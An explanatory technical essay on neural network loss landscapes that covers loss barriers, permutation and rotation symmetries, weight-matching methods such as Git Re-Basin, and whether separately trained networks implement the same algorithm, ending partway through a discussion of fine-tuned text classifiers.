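# Whether separate minima in neural network loss landscapes implement different algorithms

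## Minima, barriers and what counts as the same algorithm

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "boat", by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the total. One very common rule, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

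Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a score for how badly the network does on a set of examples. The usual procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which works out what small change to each weight would reduce the loss on a small batch of examples, makes that change, and repeats the process many thousands of times. The starting weights and the order of the examples are chosen randomly, but a single number, the seed, fixes both. Running the same program with a new seed produces different final weights, though the network may perform equally well.

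The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the network's weights. With two weights, one could draw it as hilly ground whose height is the loss. A real network has millions or billions of weights, so this picture is only an aid. Training moves downhill and ends at a minimum, which in this literature rarely means an exact lowest point. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) count any weights with loss below a small threshold as a minimum.

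*The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why large networks have a vast number of minima. A network with more weights than it needs can represent many functions that behave alike on the training data but very differently elsewhere. It can also represent the same function with many different sets of weights. So when two seeds lead to different weights, the networks may have learned different functions, or they may have learned the same function and stored it differently. We can't tell which by comparing the weights number by number.

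### The straight line between two networks

A cheap way to compare two networks is to walk from one to the other. Let $A$ and $B$ be the weights of two networks with the same layout. For any $t$ between 0 and 1, the mixture

$$(1-t)A + tB$$

is again a full set of weights, so it is a network that one can run and score. At $t=0$ it is $A$, at $t=1$ it is $B$, and at $t=1/2$ every weight is the average of its two counterparts. There is no general reason for the mixtures to work. Averaging the weights of two good networks is a different thing from averaging their answers.

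The loss barrier measures how badly the mixtures fail. Writing $L$ for the loss, Entezari and colleagues define it as

$$\sup_{t\in[0,1]} \; L\big((1-t)A + tB\big) - \big[(1-t)L(A) + tL(B)\big].$$

The bracket is what the loss would be if it changed evenly from $A$'s value to $B$'s, and the "sup" is the most that the actual loss exceeds this anywhere on the line. The difference is zero at both ends, so the barrier can never be negative.

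An older version of the formula, from Jonathan Frankle and colleagues in 2020, subtracts the plain average of the two endpoint losses from the loss at every point between them. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) still uses it. Suppose $A$ has a loss of 0.1, $B$ has a loss of 0.3, and the loss climbs evenly between them. The weighted formula gives a barrier of 0. The older one gives 0.1, because the loss at $B$ is 0.1 above the average of 0.2. The formulas agree when the endpoints have equal loss, which is why *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) treats them as interchangeable.

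Nobody computes the supremum exactly. Kwok and colleagues checked eleven evenly spaced points. Entezari and colleagues found that the midpoint value was within 0.0001 of the result of the full search, so they reported only the midpoint value.

Two trained networks have linear mode connectivity when the barrier between them is close to zero ("mode" is another word for a minimum). The threshold is a matter of convention. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical threshold as the expected noise in the loss estimate. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) adds that the two networks must have comparable losses. Without this condition, a poor network and a good one would count as connected if the loss fell evenly along the path between them, because the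 barrier would be zero.

The formula leaves open which loss to use. Entezari and colleagues and Kwok and colleagues mostly use the loss on the training data. Others use the loss on held-out test data, or replace the loss with accuracy, the share of examples the network gets right. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) uses accuracy for some of its image tasks. These measures can give different results, because the usual loss for classifiers depends on how much probability the network gives to the right label, while accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability. If the probability of the right label falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss on that example rises from about 0.11 to 0.51, but accuracy doesn't change because the right label is still the most probable.

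In practice, loss and accuracy can give different results. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, merged two networks trained on separate datasets, and the merged network beat both originals on test loss but not on accuracy. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, likewise found mixtures of text classifiers that had low loss but no consistent gain in accuracy. Kiss and colleagues tested mixtures of image classifiers after matching their units. For networks sixteen times the standard width, going a tenth of the way towards the other network raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average, but accuracy then fell towards the midpoint, so one line can contain both an improvement and an accuracy barrier. Training and test measures seem to conflict less, at least in experiments by Kwok and colleagues, where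 barriers in test error were slightly smaller than barriers in training loss but followed the same trends.

### Reordering the units

A barrier looks like evidence that two networks differ. A network with two hidden units is enough to show why it may be nothing of the kind. Let the network compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The first unit has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and the second has incoming and outgoing weights of −1. If $x$ is positive, the first unit outputs $x$ and the second outputs zero. If $x$ is negative, the first unit outputs zero and the second outputs $|x|$, which its outgoing weight turns back into $x$. The network's output is $x$ in both cases.

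Swapping the two units, along with their weights, reverses the order of the two terms in the sum but leaves the function and every step of the calculation the same. In the list of weights, however, each 1 becomes −1 and each −1 becomes 1. Halfway along the straight line between the two lists, every weight is zero, so the network outputs 0 for every input.

At point $t$ on the path, each weight is its starting value multiplied by $1-2t$. An input passes through two layers of weights, so the output is $(1-2t)^2x$. A quarter of the way along, the output has fallen to $x/4$. If the task is to return $x$ and the loss is the average squared error, both endpoints have zero loss. The midpoint's loss is the average of $x^2$, because the network there outputs zero whatever its input. So a large barrier separates two networks that implement the same algorithm.

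Permutation symmetry means that reordering the units of a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged for every input. It holds in any layer that applies the same rule to each unit separately. Ainsworth and colleagues write the reordering as a shuffle of the rows of one layer's weight matrix and a matching shuffle of the columns of the next layer's. Sharma and colleagues note that the line between two reordered versions of one trained network tends to cross a high barrier.

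The units in a layer of 512 can be ordered in 512! ways, about $10^{1166}$. For three such layers, Ainsworth and colleagues give $10^{3498}$ orderings, compared with an upper estimate of $10^{82}$ atoms in the observable universe. Each ordering is a separate point in the landscape with the same loss, and nothing in training favors one over another.

To compare two networks fairly, one first has to align them by changing one network's weights, without changing the function it computes, until its units correspond to the other's. There are too many possible orderings of the units to try them all, so the search methods in use are approximate. A successful search proves that a good ordering exists, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that none does, and Sharma and colleagues don't count such failures as evidence either way. The barrier that remains after alignment is therefore only an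 upper limit on the barrier the best ordering would leave.

Rescaling, like reordering, can change a network's weights without changing its output. With ReLU units, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number has this effect, as *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) illustrates. Suppose a network has a single weight in each of two layers, and its output is the product of the two weights times $x$. The weights (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) both give $x$, but their midpoint, (50.5, 0.505), gives about $25.5x$. With a more lopsided pair, the midpoint's output would be even further from $x$. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that in networks with ReLU-like units between the last two layers, the barrier between two minima can be arbitrarily large.

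Entezari and colleagues set rescaling aside for practical purposes, arguing that SGD tends to settle on balanced weights but is equally likely to land on any ordering of the neurons. That seems reasonable for the networks they studied. Transformers, the design behind current language models, can be changed in more ways without altering the function they compute. Theus and colleagues list four classes of such changes, ranging from reordering, the narrowest, to arbitrary invertible maps, the widest.

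### What a basin is

Researchers often describe two networks as lying "in the same basin". They usually mean that both are in a region of low loss where a straight line between any two networks crosses no barrier, a definition Kwok and colleagues state explicitly. Neyshabur and colleagues explain why the lines have to be straight. Earlier work had found curved low-loss paths between seemingly any two minima, so a definition that allowed curves would put all minima in one basin.

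Neyshabur and colleagues also complained that authors used the word "basin" loosely, and offered a stricter definition. They define a basin as a convex set of weights, which contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The loss must stay close to its average inside the set and be clearly higher just outside the edge. Juneja and colleagues drop the edge condition. They say a set of networks forms a basin if the loss of any weighted average of any number of them exceeds the weighted average of their losses by no more than a small tolerance. This is stricter than requiring a low-loss line between each pair, because three networks can have low loss along every side of the triangle they form and still have a rise in the middle.

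Other papers define "basin" differently. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, a basin is the set of points that can be reached from one minimum in a straight line while the loss stays below a chosen value. Two points in such a basin may still have a barrier between them. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the word for a region in which random noise in the weights does not change a language model's benchmark scores. For the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, the mathematics score stayed at 0.84 until the noise passed a certain size. This kind of basin describes how much noise one network tolerates, but does not directly show whether a second network lies in the same basin.

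### Four ways for two networks to be the same

"The same algorithm" needs to be defined as carefully as "the same basin". The weakest claim is that two networks give the same outputs on the training data. This is easy to test, but it is little evidence that the networks compute those outputs in the same way. Suppose every boat in the training photographs is on water and every car is on a road. One network may classify by the shape of the object and another by the background, and both will label every training photograph correctly.

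A network that classifies images by shape and one that classifies them by background can disagree when the background changes. This suggests a stronger test of whether two networks implement the same algorithm, which is whether they are sensitive to the same changes in the input. Lubana and colleagues base their definition of mechanistic similarity on this test. They suppose that a set of independent attributes, such as shape and background, generates each input. A network is invariant to an attribute if altering that attribute doesn't raise its loss, and two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same attributes. The network that uses shape still recognizes a boat on a road but the one that uses background does not, so the two are mechanistically dissimilar.

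The test for mechanistic similarity does not examine a network's internals, despite its name. It measures only whether the loss rises when the data is altered, not how the outputs change. Two networks that both rely on shape and ignore the background can therefore pass as similar even if one labels a hovercraft "boat" and the other labels it "car". They would fail a stricter standard that requires the same outputs on all inputs. Any two networks that meet this stricter standard are also mechanistically similar, because their losses must match however one alters the data.

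Two networks can agree on every output and still use different methods. For example, one program can sum the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ by adding them one at a time, and another can multiply $n$ by $n+1$ and halve the result. Both give the same answer for every $n$. The last and most demanding sense of sameness is that two networks carry out the same internal computation, which can be established only by studying the steps between input and output.

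People ordinarily use "algorithm" in this last sense, with the steps described at a level above single weights. Otherwise, swapping two units would count as a new algorithm. This leaves the term a little vague, because two networks can follow the same steps with slightly different numbers and so disagree on a borderline input.

### Three views

Researchers have drawn different conclusions about how the loss landscape relates to the computation. On one view, minima are copies of a single solution. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most networks found by SGD share one basin once their units are suitably reordered. If so, a new random seed would mostly change which units perform each part of the computation.

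Lubana and colleagues argue that if a barrier between two networks remains after allowing for symmetries, the networks rely on different attributes of the input. Juneja and colleagues make a related claim about text classifiers, linking the basin a network ends up in to how it handles unfamiliar sentences.

The remaining view is that basins do not correspond to algorithms. Networks in one basin may use different algorithms, networks in separate basins may use the same algorithm, and curved low-loss paths can connect networks that use different mechanisms.

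## The view that minima are copies of one solution up to symmetry

Swapping two units can put a large barrier between two networks that do exactly the same thing. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that the barriers between separately trained networks also come only from differences in unit order. Stated informally, their conjecture is that most networks SGD finds belong to one set, whose members' units can be reordered so that no barrier remains on the straight line between any two members. If they are right, the landscape has a vast number of separate low regions only because it repeats one region in every possible unit order.

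The formal version of the conjecture applies only to networks above some unspecified width (the number of units in a layer), and only to minima that SGD is likely to reach.

A small example from Ainsworth and colleagues shows why the conjecture needs the restriction to SGD. They set the weights of two tiny networks by hand. Each has two hidden layers of two units and must decide whether a point in a square lies in the top left quarter, meaning that $x_1<0$ and $x_2>0$. One network deals with $x_2$ in its first layer and $x_1$ in its second, and the other works in the opposite order. Both compute

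$$-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$$

everywhere in the square, so they never disagree there. Yet there are only four ways to order the units, and all four leave a barrier. Two networks can therefore compute the same function without being reordered copies of each other. This doesn't refute the conjecture, since SGD didn't produce these weights. It does mean that when trained networks can be aligned, the explanation has to involve training as well as the architecture.

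### The first tests

Entezari and colleagues could try every ordering of the hidden units only in networks with a single hidden layer of up to 16 units, because 16 units already have about $2\times10^{13}$ orderings. They also proved that for two networks with one hidden layer of $h$ units and random, untrained weights, with high probability some reordering makes the output of a mixture of the networks close to the same mixture of their outputs. The error shrinks roughly like $h^{-1/(2d+4)}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, which is very slow. For an image of 784 pixels the exponent is $-1/1572$, so making the network a thousand times wider improves the bound by less than half a percent. The theorem makes the conjecture more plausible, but we can learn little from it about networks of realistic size.

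Their main evidence was indirect. They made copies of one trained network by shuffling its units at random, then compared the barriers between these copies with the barriers between networks trained from different seeds. Across more than 3,000 networks, the two sets of barriers looked very similar. Both rose and then fell as the networks got wider, and both grew with depth.

Ainsworth and colleagues point out that this comparison would give the same result if trained networks fell into many different families, with barriers both within and between them. Similar barriers before alignment therefore don't show that aligning the networks would remove the barriers.

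Entezari and colleagues searched for good orderings with simulated annealing, a method that tries random changes and mostly keeps those that help. It removed the barrier for some shallow networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but failed for VGG and ResNet, two families of deep image networks. It also failed on shuffled copies of a single VGG or ResNet, where a perfect ordering exists, so its failure on separately trained networks is weak evidence that they lack a good ordering.

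### Matching the units of two networks

Git Re-Basin, the method that Ainsworth and colleagues published in 2022, made the search fast enough to test the conjecture directly. It comes in several versions, and the simplest is activation matching. One runs both networks on the same training examples and records each unit's outputs. Let $z_i^A$ be the list of outputs of unit $i$ in network $A$, and $z_j^B$ the same for unit $j$ in network $B$. For each layer, the method looks for the pairing $\pi$ that minimizes

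$$\sum_i \big\| z_i^A - z_{\pi(i)}^B \big\|^2 .$$

Reordering doesn't change the total size of $B$'s outputs, so this is the same as maximizing the sum of the products $z_i^A\cdot z_{\pi(i)}^B$.

This is a linear assignment problem, like giving each worker a different job to maximize the total of known payoffs. Choosing the highest-scoring pair first can lead to a lower total. Suppose unit 1 of $A$ scores 5 with unit 1 of $B$ and 4 with unit 2, while unit 2 of $A$ scores 4 with unit 1 of $B$ and 1 with unit 2. Choosing the 5 leaves only the 1, for a total of 6, but the other pairing gives 8. Standard algorithms find the best total without listing every ordering. Activation matching solves one such problem for each layer independently.

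Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the reordering of $B$ that brings its weights as close as possible to $A$'s, measured by the sum of squared differences. The layers now interact, because reordering one layer also rearranges the incoming weights of the next. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best ordering for all layers at once is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is likely to exist. With every other layer held fixed, though, choosing the order of one layer is again a linear assignment problem. The score for pairing unit $i$ of $A$ with unit $j$ of $B$ is

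$$\sum_k a^{\text{in}}_{ik}\, b^{\text{in}}_{jk} \;+\; \sum_m a^{\text{out}}_{mi}\, b^{\text{out}}_{mj},$$

where the $a$'s and $b$'s are the units' incoming and outgoing weights, and $B$'s neighboring layers are in their current order. Two units score highly if they read from matching units and write to matching units.

The full procedure is short:

1. Start with $B$'s units in their original order.
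2. Go through the hidden layers in random order. At each layer, fill in the table of scores, solve the assignment problem and reorder the units.
3. Repeat the sweep until no layer changes.

The procedure must stop because every change increases the total similarity between the two sets of weights, so no ordering can repeat, and the number of orderings is finite. It may still stop at an ordering that no single-layer change can improve even though a better one exists. In the handful of cases where Ainsworth and colleagues shuffled a network themselves and used the algorithm to undo the shuffle, it recovered the original ordering exactly, in three or four passes.

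The repeated sweeps greatly improved accuracy when Ainsworth and colleagues averaged two ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The averaged network labeled 51% of images correctly after full weight matching, compared with about 7% after only one pass over the layers.

A version that takes more compute starts from the weight matching solution and adjusts the ordering by gradient descent to minimize the loss of the averaged network. It gave the best results by a fairly small margin.

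### What reordering achieved

On MNIST, all these versions removed the barrier between simple networks with three hidden layers. Ainsworth and colleagues also trained ResNet20 networks from different seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, and reduced the barrier between them to zero. No one had done this before for independently trained ResNets. Alignment takes seconds to minutes, so the result is easy to check.

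Matching removed the barrier only for very wide networks. At the standard width, a barrier remained, and it shrank as the networks got wider. The widest ResNet20 for which they report a matching time was 32 times the standard width. On ImageNet, with a ResNet50 of standard width, matching reduced the barrier by 67%. They suspect that a wider network would remove the rest, which fits the conjecture's condition on width but remains a guess.

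Their list of known failures includes narrow networks, networks early in training, VGG networks on MNIST, and some MNIST networks trained with an unsuitable learning rate (the size of the training steps). They suggest that the method fails on narrow networks either because the algorithm misses a good ordering of the units or because the networks differ by something other than unit order.

Widening networks may not steadily lower the barrier that remains between them after reordering their neurons. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* studies two-layer networks that learn to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. In these networks, the remaining barrier shows double descent, meaning that it falls, rises and falls again as width grows. So a barrier at one moderate width is weak evidence about the barrier at larger widths.

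Some of the best evidence for this view comes from pruning rather than from loss barriers. Sharma and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 and found which connections one of them could do without by repeatedly deleting its smallest weights and retraining the rest. They then reordered the other network's units to match the first, removed the same connections, rewound the remaining weights to an earlier stage of training and retrained it. The second network reached full accuracy with as little as about 7% of its weights. Without the reordering, the same pruning failed at every level. So besides being joined by a low-loss line, the two networks relied on broadly the same connections once their units were matched.

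The same ordering also worked throughout training. Sharma and colleagues computed it from the finished networks and applied it to earlier snapshots of the same two runs. With this alignment, the barrier in classification error was between 3 and 8 percentage points at every stage, compared with about 70 points between the finished networks without alignment.

### Why transformers need more than reordering

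Reordering alone does much worse on transformers because of how their layers pass information to each other. Each position in the input has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds its results back. In an ordinary network, a function such as ReLU acts on each number separately, so mixing the numbers would change the result. In the residual stream, the only nonlinear step is normalization, which rescales the whole list to a standard size rather than acting on each number separately.

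RMSNorm, a common form of normalization, scales the residual stream vector by a factor that depends only on the vector's length, which rotation doesn't change. One can therefore rotate the whole residual stream and adjust the weights that read from and write to it, and the transformer will compute exactly the same function. Two training runs may differ by any rotation, and reordering the coordinates usually can't undo the difference because it only swaps whole axes.

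Theus and colleagues built an alignment method around this fact. In their list of four classes of function-preserving changes, each class contains the one before it:

| Class | What it allows | Where it arises in a transformer layer |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reordering units | Feed-forward units with a smooth rule such as GELU |
| Semi-permutation | Reordering, and splitting one unit's contribution into shares | Feed-forward units with ReLU; attention heads |
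| Orthogonal | Rotating or reflecting | The residual stream |
| Invertible | Any linear change that can be undone | The matrices inside each attention head |

Semi-permutations are possible because some parts of the network can be split without changing the result. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x)+\mathrm{ReLU}((1-\alpha)x)$, so two units that receive 30% and 70% of one unit's input can replace it. Attention heads, which move information between positions in the input, behave similarly because the layer adds up their outputs.

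The largest class arises inside each head. One pair of matrices, $W^Q$ and $W^K$, determines how strongly one position attends to another, and only their product matters. For any invertible matrix $U$,

$$(W^Q U)\,\big(U^{-1}(W^K)^\top\big) = W^Q (W^K)^\top .$$

An attention head's query and key matrices can look completely different in two networks even though the head does the same thing. So can its value and output matrices, which determine what information the head copies. Theus and colleagues therefore compare heads using the product of each pair.

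Many transformers instead use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average. Theus and colleagues move this subtraction into the neighboring weights, so that only RMSNorm remains.

Their alignment starts with a version of weight matching that also finds a rotation. "Learned matching" then refines the result. It repeatedly mixes the two networks at a random point near the middle of the line, measures the loss, and adjusts the orderings and the rotation to lower it. They tested it on small six-layer transformers trained from scratch: Vision Transformers for images and a reduced GPT-2 for text. The barriers, measured on held-out data, were:

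| Alignment | Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, residual stream reordered only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of rotation. Allowing rotation removed all of the remaining barrier for images and about three quarters of it for text. The text networks still fall short of linear connectivity. If the loss is in natural logarithms, as is usual, a barrier of 0.41 means that the worst mixture gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) about a third less probability, on geometric average, than the original networks do. Without alignment, the worst mixture gives it only about one eightieth of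 the original networks' probability.

When the symmetries are exact, I don't think learned matching creates the connection between minima, even though it uses the loss to choose the rotation. A rotation with matching changes to the weights can't alter what the network computes, so the search only picks one of many equivalent versions. The corrections were also mostly small, with angles under 45 degrees, and the orderings from weight matching hardly changed.

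### Newer architectures and larger datasets

Many large language models are mixture-of-experts models, which contain several subnetworks ("experts") and a gate that sets how much each one contributes. In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) showed that such a model's function stays the same if the experts are reordered, or if the same amount is added to every expert's gate score, because the gate's output depends only on differences between scores. They proved that, under mild conditions, the gate has no other symmetries. After matching two models' experts, and the units inside them, they found linear connectivity in several kinds of mixture, including ones that use only a few experts for each input.

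The evidence from large transformers is less favorable. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, studied rotary position encoding, which most current language models use to track word order. It rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text. This rotation sits between $W^Q$ and $W^K$, so a change $U$ cancels out only if applying it before or after the rotation gives the same result. For a head with 64 dimensions, this reduces the number of free parameters in $U$ from 4,096 to 64. Having far fewer equivalent versions to search through ought to make alignment easier.

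Linear connectivity after alignment depended on how much of the network was retrained. Resetting and retraining only the first attention layer, with everything else frozen, produced networks that were linearly connected after alignment. This is a mild test, since the networks still shared most of their weights. Resetting all the attention and feed-forward layers produced linearly connected networks only on small datasets, and not on ImageNet or three large text collections, despite an extensive search over head orderings and seeds.

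This is the most serious evidence against the conjecture for modern models, but it doesn't refute it. Tran and colleagues note that nobody has a complete list of the symmetries of a deep transformer, and that there is no general way to certify that an alignment is the best one. The procedure they describe also doesn't search over rotations of the residual stream, which made a large difference for Theus and colleagues, who haven't tested their own method on large models. It is still unknown whether two independently trained language models of realistic size share a basin.

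### Aligning a pair and aligning a whole set

Nearly all of these successes involve two networks at a time. Sharma and colleagues showed that this leaves an important part of the conjecture untested. They distinguish two claims:

- **Weak connectivity:** for every pair $A$ and $B$, some reordering of $B$ removes the barrier. The reordering of $B$ may be different for every partner.
- **Strong connectivity:** every network gets one ordering of its own, and all the reordered networks are then linearly connected to one another.

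Only strong connectivity puts all the networks in one basin. The informal conjecture describes strong connectivity, but Sharma and colleagues found that the experiments up to 2024 supported only the weak claim.

Suppose we reorder the neurons of networks $A$ and $B$ to match a third network, $C$. Even if the loss then stays low along the straight lines from $A$ to $C$ and from $B$ to $C$, it may still rise along the line between $A$ and $B$. This couldn't happen if all three were exact reordered copies, because a correct alignment would make $A$ and $B$ both identical to $C$, and therefore to each other.

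Sharma and colleagues ran this test on VGG-16 and ResNet-20 networks. Aligning $A$ and $B$ through $C$ left much higher barriers than aligning them directly. The barriers fell as the networks got wider, so they conjecture that strong connectivity holds for sufficiently wide networks. The matching algorithm could also be causing the higher barriers, since an ordering that is good enough for one pair might have small errors that only show up with a third network.

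One result for larger groups is encouraging. Ainsworth and colleagues trained five MNIST networks from different seeds, repeatedly aligned each one to the average of the others, and then averaged all five. The merged network got 98.3% of test images right, against 98.5% to 98.7% for the originals. Something close to strong connectivity therefore seems to hold for simple networks on an easy task.

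*Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) identifies a flaw in this procedure. At the start, the other networks are unaligned, so their average may not work at all and is a poor target for alignment. The paper proposes merging in pairs instead, so that eight networks become four, then two, then one. This takes more computation but ensures that each step aligns one network to another that should already work.

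### From a shared basin to the same computation

Even if strong connectivity holds for all sufficiently wide networks, it doesn't follow that they have all learned the same thing. A LessWrong post on the method, *git re basin merging models modulo permutation symmetries*, suggests that independent networks might differ in the permutation of their weights and not in the function they compute. Entezari and colleagues come close to this when they discuss what would follow "if all basins in the loss landscape are basically the same function". But the conjecture is only about loss. An exact reordered copy of a network computes the same function by the same steps, while a network that shares a basin with another after reordering needs only to have low loss and to be joined to it by a line of networks that also have low loss.

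The five MNIST networks came close to sharing a basin, since their average worked, but they can't all be reordered copies of one another. Their test losses ranged from 0.111 to 0.153, and reordering can't change a network's loss on any input. The merged network's test loss was 0.073, lower than any of theirs, which would also be impossible if the five were copies.

Other symmetries hold only on the data. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which some weights are fixed at random values by design. This makes the units in a layer permanently different from one another, so swapping two of them should change what the network computes. If the difference is strong enough, each feature tends to appear in the same unit in every training run, and one can average the networks without aligning them.

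But the units may remain interchangeable in practice. A unit with no input from one pixel may be able to estimate that pixel's brightness from neighboring pixels, and so replace a unit that does receive it. The two versions agree on ordinary images, where neighboring pixels are related, but may disagree on images where they aren't. Networks that differ by such a swap are copies only on ordinary images, and a barrier measured on those images wouldn't reveal the difference.

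Bürgin and colleagues give a reason not to treat unaligned merging as proof that training finds one natural solution. Large fixed weights make the units agree across runs partly by limiting what they can learn, so some of the agreement comes from the design.

### The argument from ensembles

The success of ensembles counts against the idea that trained networks are copies. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, which usually improves accuracy when the networks are trained from different seeds. Averaging exact copies would not improve accuracy, because they all make the same predictions.

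For squared error, one can say exactly how much an ensemble gains. If $K$ networks predict $f_1,\dots,f_K$, their average is $\bar f$ and the right answer is $y$, then

$$(\bar f-y)^2 \;=\; \frac1K\sum_i (f_i-y)^2 \;-\; \frac1K\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)^2 .$$

The last term measures how much the networks disagree. Suppose the right answer is 1 and two networks predict 0.9 and 0.5. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The ensemble predicts 0.7, with a squared error of 0.09. The gain of 0.04 equals the disagreement term. So whenever an ensemble does better than its members on average, the members must compute different functions.

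This rules out exact copies but not a shared basin, because networks at different points in one basin can give different answers while all having low loss. Ainsworth and colleagues found some evidence that one basin can provide part of an ensemble's benefit. They trained 32 MNIST networks, each on a random half of the data, and merged them into one. The merged network was about as well calibrated as an ensemble, where calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match how often the answers are right. But when they trained two networks on different mixes of CIFAR-100 classes, the ensemble, which averages the networks' predictions, did better than the merged network, which averages their weights.

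Defenders of the conjecture can therefore accept the evidence from ensembles only if they give up the claim that trained networks are copies of one solution. Entezari and colleagues in effect give it up when they suggest looking for diverse solutions within a single basin.

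## The view that a barrier between minima marks a different mechanism

The gains from ensembles show that trained networks often compute different functions, but not where in the loss landscape the differences lie. In 2022, two groups proposed that a barrier that survives alignment is a sign that two networks rely on different features of the input. Juneja and colleagues studied text classifiers, and Lubana and colleagues studied image classifiers trained on pictures with planted cues.

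### A hundred versions of one text classifier

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the main networks in the text study for an earlier paper, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, to find out whether a network learns the same rules of language each time it is trained. They took BERT, a transformer already trained on a large body of text, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrower task) 100 times. Every run began from the same BERT weights. Only the starting weights of the final classifying layer and the order of the examples changed.

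In the MNLI task, the network is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The seed made little difference on held-out MNLI examples, where all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8% and pairs of networks gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had built a different test, HANS, to catch networks that score well by using shortcuts. It targets three of them:

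| Shortcut | Assumption | Example where the shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise implies anything one can build from its words | "The judge thanked the lawyer" / "The lawyer thanked the judge" |
| Subsequence | A premise implies any unbroken run of its words | "The nurse near the driver waved" / "The driver waved" |
| Constituent | A premise implies any complete phrase inside it | "If the guest left, the host slept" / "The guest left" |

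Each HANS example is labeled only by whether the premise implies the hypothesis, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. On the examples where the lexical overlap shortcut fails, the 100 networks' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. On the simplest of these, where the subject and object are swapped, it ranged from 0% to 66%. McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss landscape contains many minima that training could equally well reach, so the seed in effect determines which one it finds, but they didn't examine the landscape to check.

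### The convexity gap

Juneja and colleagues began with the five networks that did best on the lexical overlap examples and the five that did worst, and measured the loss of their mixtures on ordinary MNLI data. The loss stayed low between two good networks and between two bad ones, but rose between a good one and a bad one. This was surprising because Neyshabur and colleagues had found that image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights are linearly connected.

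Comparing all 100 networks required a measure of distance between them. The ordinary barrier compares each mixture only with the two endpoints, so it can miss a hump that follows a dip. Suppose the loss is 0.4 at both ends of the line and at the midpoint, but 0.2 a quarter and three quarters of the way along. The barrier is zero because the loss never exceeds 0.4, even though the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.4 between the two dips.

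The convexity gap catches this hump. It is the largest barrier between any two points on the line, not just between its ends. If $\mathrm{BH}(A,B)$ is the ordinary barrier, then

$$\mathrm{CG}(A,B) = \sup_{\gamma,\beta\in[0,1]} \mathrm{BH}\big(\gamma A+(1-\gamma)B,\;\; \beta A+(1-\beta)B\big).$$

In the example, the convexity gap is 0.2. In practice, the researchers measured the loss at every tenth of the way along each line, on a random sample of 512 examples.

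They then grouped the networks by spectral clustering, which maps items into a new space where those separated by small distances sit close together, then looks for groups there. They also scored each network by how much closer it lies to the center of one group than to the center of the other. The calculation uses no HANS examples, so if the groups differ on HANS, the landscape for ordinary data can be used to infer something about how the networks behave on unfamiliar data.

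### What the clusters have in common

The MNLI networks fell into a cluster of 88 and a cluster of 12. Juneja and colleagues repeated the procedure on two more tasks, training 100 networks on QQP and 48 on CoLA. The QQP task is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. Its companion test, PAWS-QQP, contains questions with their words rearranged, which often changes the meaning, as with "Can I fly from Rome to Oslo?" and "Can I fly from Oslo to Rome?" The CoLA task is to decide whether a sentence is acceptable English. CoLA has its own harder test, with sentences from linguistics papers that weren't used for the training set.

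The clusters' average scores were:

| Task | Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Ordinary examples, accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI | HANS lexical overlap, accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP | Ordinary examples, F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP | PAWS-QQP, F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA | Ordinary examples, Matthews correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA | Unfamiliar sources, Matthews correlation | 0.537 | 0.576 |

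(F1 penalizes both missed duplicates and false alarms. The Matthews correlation is 0 for guessing. For both, 1 is perfect.)

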